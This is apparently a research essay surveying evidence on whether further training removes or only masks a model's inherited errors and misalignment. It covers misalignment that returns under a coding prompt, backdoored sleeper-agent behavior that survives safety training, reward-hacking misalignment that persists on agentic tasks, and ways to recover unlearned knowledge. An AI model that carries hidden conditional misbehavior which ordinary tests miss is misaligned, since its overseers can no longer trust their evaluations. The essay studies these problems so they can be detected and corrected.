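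Removing a factual error means that the model stops giving the wrong answer to ordinary questions, though it may still be able to produce that answer. A model that has been corrected for saying 1900 was a leap year should still be able to explain that it was one under the Julian rule. Much of the research on masking concerns abilities, such as writing abusive text, or knowledge that developers want to delete, which is the subject of machine unlearning. With a factual error, a surviving ability to produce the wrong answer is weaker evidence that the error remains, since a corrected model would have that ability too.

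### Sampling many answers

The easiest check is to sample answers, since greedy decoding can miss an error, as it did with the planted ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sampling also often reveals supposedly deleted information. *Leak@k* (2025) studies how this leakage grows with repeated attempts. In one of its examples, a model gives the first token of the deleted answer a low probability, but gives the rest a much higher probability once sampling picks that token.

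Sampling can show that an error remains, but failing to find it only limits how common it could be. If the error never appears in $n$ independent samples, its true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 2,400 answers without the error would put the rate below about 0.13%. That limit applies only to the prompts in the test. One should also not expect preference fine-tuning to bring the rate to exactly zero, because at any β above zero the ideal solution reduces an answer's probability by only a finite factor.

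### Retraining the model briefly

Another test is to fine-tune the corrected model on a few examples of the old behavior and measure how quickly the behavior returns. The test also needs a comparison model that never had the behavior, because almost any model can learn an error from examples. The result suggests that some of the behavior remained only if the corrected model learns it faster than the comparison model does.

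*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares how quickly models relearn Korean or arithmetic after being made to unlearn it. Models that had unlearned the material through any of three methods relearned it quickly when retrained. Students with random starting weights, distilled from these models, behaved like them but relearned the material substantially more slowly. Two models can therefore perform alike in ordinary tests but differ greatly in how easily retraining restores the old behavior.

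Reading a model's internal activity may give some of the same information without retraining. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much deleted knowledge remains identifiable in a model's internal representations. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, attacks to recover this knowledge were more successful when more of it remained.

### What DPO changes inside a model

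The best-known evidence that preference training masks behavior comes from a small, old model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, write less abusive text. They looked at the neurons in part of each layer, whose combined output is

$$\sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activity that reaches the neurons, and $g$ is a fixed function. The vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the model's activity. To find neurons that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's activity, then looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights.

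Lee and colleagues used DPO to train a model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless texts. This reduced its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The training barely changed the weights, and the neurons that promote toxic text kept their output vectors. Small changes across many layers shifted the input to these neurons so that it activated them less. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of just seven of these neurons by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, and the text was no less fluent.

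This is a clear case of masking, but the toxicity came from GPT-2's general training text, not from a teacher model's answers. Restoring it also required editing the weights, which users of a hosted model can't do. But if the weight changes that mask a behavior are small, they might be undone by accident. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists quantization, which rounds weights to save memory, among the ways to recover unlearned knowledge, since the rounding may erase small changes.

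In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of the explanation. They took GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to its level after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reduced the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing those neurons alone reduced it only to 0.488.

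Most of the reduction came from slight shifts across nearly all the neurons studied. Some promoted toxicity less, while others counteracted it more. Changing all the neurons that helped reduce toxicity brought Llama's score down to 0.278. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere might bring them back. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments reduce toxicity instead of restoring it. A change spread over so many neurons might also be harder to reverse with a small edit like the one Lee and colleagues made.

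More recent work mostly agrees that preference training and reinforcement learning adjust what a model already has:

- *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares base models of 4 and 7 billion parameters with versions trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning. SFT added many new internal features, while reinforcement learning mainly changed how strongly the model used existing ones.
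- *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which DPO changed internal activity less, or less consistently, than reinforcement learning on fresh answers did.
- *MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO's effect as approximately the addition of one fixed direction to the model's activity. If that were exact, subtracting the direction would restore the old behavior.

If reinforcement learning also preserves existing features when it follows SFT, the features that cause an inherited error may remain in the model and only be used less. This is an inference, because none of these comparisons tracks a teacher's error through both stages. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) also cautions that such comparisons need to be calibrated against the differences between repeated training runs, and that behavior can change a lot when internal representations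 change little.

Harmful training can mask good behavior too. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), SFT with LoRA made a model comply with harmful requests, but its layers still showed a tendency to refuse. ORPO, a method that combines preferences with SFT, overwrote that tendency more thoroughly. So combining a preference signal with examples of the desired answer may change a model more deeply than either does alone, at least when the training is harmful.

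### Traces of fine-tuning in activations

Even without knowing what to look for, one can sometimes tell what a model learned in fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They included models trained to believe false facts, to give bad advice or, through number sequences, to love cats. The method is simple:

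1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts.
2. Average the difference in their internal activity over each of the first five tokens.
3. Convert these differences into the words they most resemble, or add them to the fine-tuned model's activity and read what it writes.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". GPT-5, acting as an investigator, identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had these results and could send five prompts. Without the results, it identified the purpose for 39% with 50 prompts.

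But a missing trace doesn't show that the behavior is gone. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The false beliefs also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning partly explains the fading trace in that model, but they weakened considerably less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Ordinary chat training also left little or no trace. Instruction data is usually varied, so this method would probably miss many inherited errors even before any corrective training.

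Comparing several students of the same teacher may work better for hidden traits. Such a trait pushes the weights in a consistent direction whichever of the teacher's datasets a student trains on, while the effects of particular tasks vary. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used this to recover the animal preferences from subliminal learning without knowing what they were. Removing the direction from the weights suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of task performance. The same approach might find a teacher's consistent errors, though those would be harder to separate from the teacher's other consistent behavior.

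### Misbehavior that returns with a coding prompt

The most direct way to test for masking is to make the prompt resemble the flawed training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment*, using the insecure-code dataset that had produced emergent misalignment. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat requests and GPT-4.1's helpful answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked the fine-tuned models the usual eight questions, on subjects unrelated to code.

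They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt didn't ask for anything harmful, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 of the benign chat examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

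| Model and training | Ordinary questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mix | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mix | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code in the mix | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 benign examples | near 0 | 0.41% |

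A model trained on the 20% mixture would therefore pass the ordinary test and still give a misaligned answer more than one time in five under the coding prompt. This prompt produced misaligned answers even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Wang and colleagues had earlier found misalignment from insecure code only once 75% of the data was bad, but it may have been present below that level and appeared only in coding contexts.

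The SFT loss again explains this, because a malicious character who appears only around code fits both the insecure code and the helpful chats. Once that character appears, the model still misbehaves broadly, including on subjects unrelated to programming.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes and 80% safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to "hey I feel bored" or similar general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It scored as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness.

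Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control from the first work on emergent misalignment, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Models trained on this data had seemed harmless. But when the researchers presented the eight questions as class material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time, so the earlier conclusion holds up better for that model.

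These tests worked because the researchers knew what was wrong with the data. A developer who hadn't noticed the flaw wouldn't know to mention fish, and some triggers are much harder to guess. In one experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples gave answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. The researchers used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training so that the model would associate the odd answers with the prompt and behave normally without it.

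Inoculation mostly worked when there was no system prompt. But with the training prompt and the unusual format, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes triggered the same response. In other experiments, training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning reduced conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it.

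### Two readings of the 0.41%

After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o still misbehaved at a rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt, which can be read in two ways. The first is that most of the misbehavior was really gone. The rate under that prompt rose with the share of insecure code and reached 25.0% at a share of 90%, so it was presumably at least that high before the benign training. The benign training would then have removed more than 98% of the misbehavior. If it had only taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, the coding prompt should have brought back much more of the misbehavior.

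The other reading is that some misbehavior remained and the ordinary test missed it. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high with the coding prompt as without it. The exact ratio is uncertain, because there were roughly ten misaligned answers against one, out of 2,400 per condition, and the misbehavior was concentrated in two of the eight questions. But the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and again when the benign examples used Alpaca's instructions. At a rate of 0.41%, a million requests with the coding prompt would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

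The benign training seems to have removed most of the behavior and made the rest harder to find. The order of training matters a great deal, though, and here the benign data came last. The 6,000 insecure-code examples made up 37.5% of the combined data in this experiment, compared with 20% in the mixture, yet the remaining rate was about 50 times lower. In a mixture, the model keeps training on bad code until the end, which maintains the conditional habit. That reinforcement stops when the benign data comes afterwards. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as the total number of training steps, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

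The later stage in this experiment was supervised fine-tuning on good answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the inherited behavior would have remained after DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Misbehavior that survives preference training

The closest evidence on preference training comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), as summarized by Dubiński and colleagues. The models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions with tools. That is the highest figure among several tests, so the typical amount was presumably lower.

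This fits the mathematics of preference training. The ideal solution is defined separately for each prompt, and the objective covers only the prompts in the training set. If none of them is an agentic task, the objective doesn't determine how the model should behave in one, even with a perfect judge and a low β. The correction has to generalize from chat, and in this case it did so only partly. To correct errors inherited from instruction data, preference prompts should therefore cover the kinds of instruction that the teacher got wrong.

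Deliberately planted behavior can be even more persistent. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and the behavior could survive SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause failures and train against them. An accidental error lacks such an exact trigger, so it may be easier to remove. But the result shows that the usual kinds of further training can leave conditional behavior intact.

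### Doubts about rapid recovery

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether quick recovery from emergent misalignment shows that the misbehavior was shallow and easy to remove. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the reverse order, starting and ending with safe advice. Throughout training, they tested the models on the eight standard questions.

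The first results suggested that misalignment could be removed very effectively. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, but about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment. When Rao and colleagues gave the model the risky advice again, it even stayed aligned, as if the safe examples had made it resistant.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the corrected model again, and they report that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. The evidence for this second finding is less clear, because their plot for the matched data still shows the model becoming aligned again soon after the switch. The original result may have occurred because the model had linked safe advice to long answers, which would itself be a kind of conditional behavior.

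The relapse doesn't prove masking either, because the same risky advice had also misaligned the original model. It would suggest masking if the corrected model relapsed faster than the original had changed, but Rao and colleagues don't establish that. They also looked for an internal sign of misalignment by tracking how the direction of the weight changes turned during training. Earlier work had reported a sharp turn as misalignment began, but the turns they saw did not consistently coincide with changes in behavior.

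This result comes from a single model trained by SFT on one main dataset, with only 400 answers per test. It doesn't overturn the recovery that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o after 200 or fewer correct examples, but it is a good reason to match answer lengths in similar experiments. It also doesn't show that emergent misalignment isn't real, since Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves.

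### The case for real removal

The strongest behavioral evidence for removal comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They built 12 datasets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each dataset has good and harmful answers to the same prompts. They misaligned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on the harmful answers from one dataset, then fine-tuned them on the good answers from each of the 12.

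Training on good answers from almost any one of the sets brought misalignment close to zero on 240 broad prompts, regardless of which task had caused it. For example, a model misaligned by training on bad tutoring could recover by training on good summaries. If the new training had only hidden the misbehavior on prompts like its own examples, the misbehavior should have remained on the other tasks.

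The test was also more demanding than the usual eight questions. Askin and colleagues had found that misalignment spreads most strongly to prompts that share the harmful data's task, and that sharing its topic has less effect. The 240 prompts covered all four tasks equally, so the test had a fair chance of detecting a habit tied to the original task. It could still have missed a narrower trigger, such as the wording or format of the harmful examples. Like the experiment with 10,000 benign examples, this one used supervised training.

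An inherited error may also be easier to remove than GPT-2's toxicity. *SoK* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning, notes that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more separate and easier to control than knowledge from pretraining. Small weight changes can also be enough to install a behavior. Rao and colleagues misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. If a small change can create a behavior, a small change might also remove it, so the tiny weight changes that Lee and colleagues measured aren't in themselves a sign of masking. This argument is weaker for misconceptions that the student learned in pretraining and that the teacher's answers only reinforced.

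Removal should be most complete when the new data corrects the same inputs that produced the error. Suppose a student model learned from its teacher that 1900 was a leap year, and a developer then trains it on correct answers to the same questions in the same wording. The student now minimizes its loss by answering those questions correctly, so the old answer no longer fits the latest data in any context. The benign chats in the GPT-4o experiment did not correct the model's behavior on coding prompts in this way. Wang and colleagues did train their insecure-code model on secure code, and testing such a model with the coding prompt would show whether this removes the remaining behavior.

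A developer who has found and corrected the bad answers can avoid the question by training a new copy of the base model on the repaired data, as iterative label refinement does. If the original data is unavailable, the developer can instead distill the corrected model into a student with fresh weights. But if the distillation prompts include a trigger that the developer doesn't know about, the corrected model may answer them badly and teach the student to do the same when the trigger appears.
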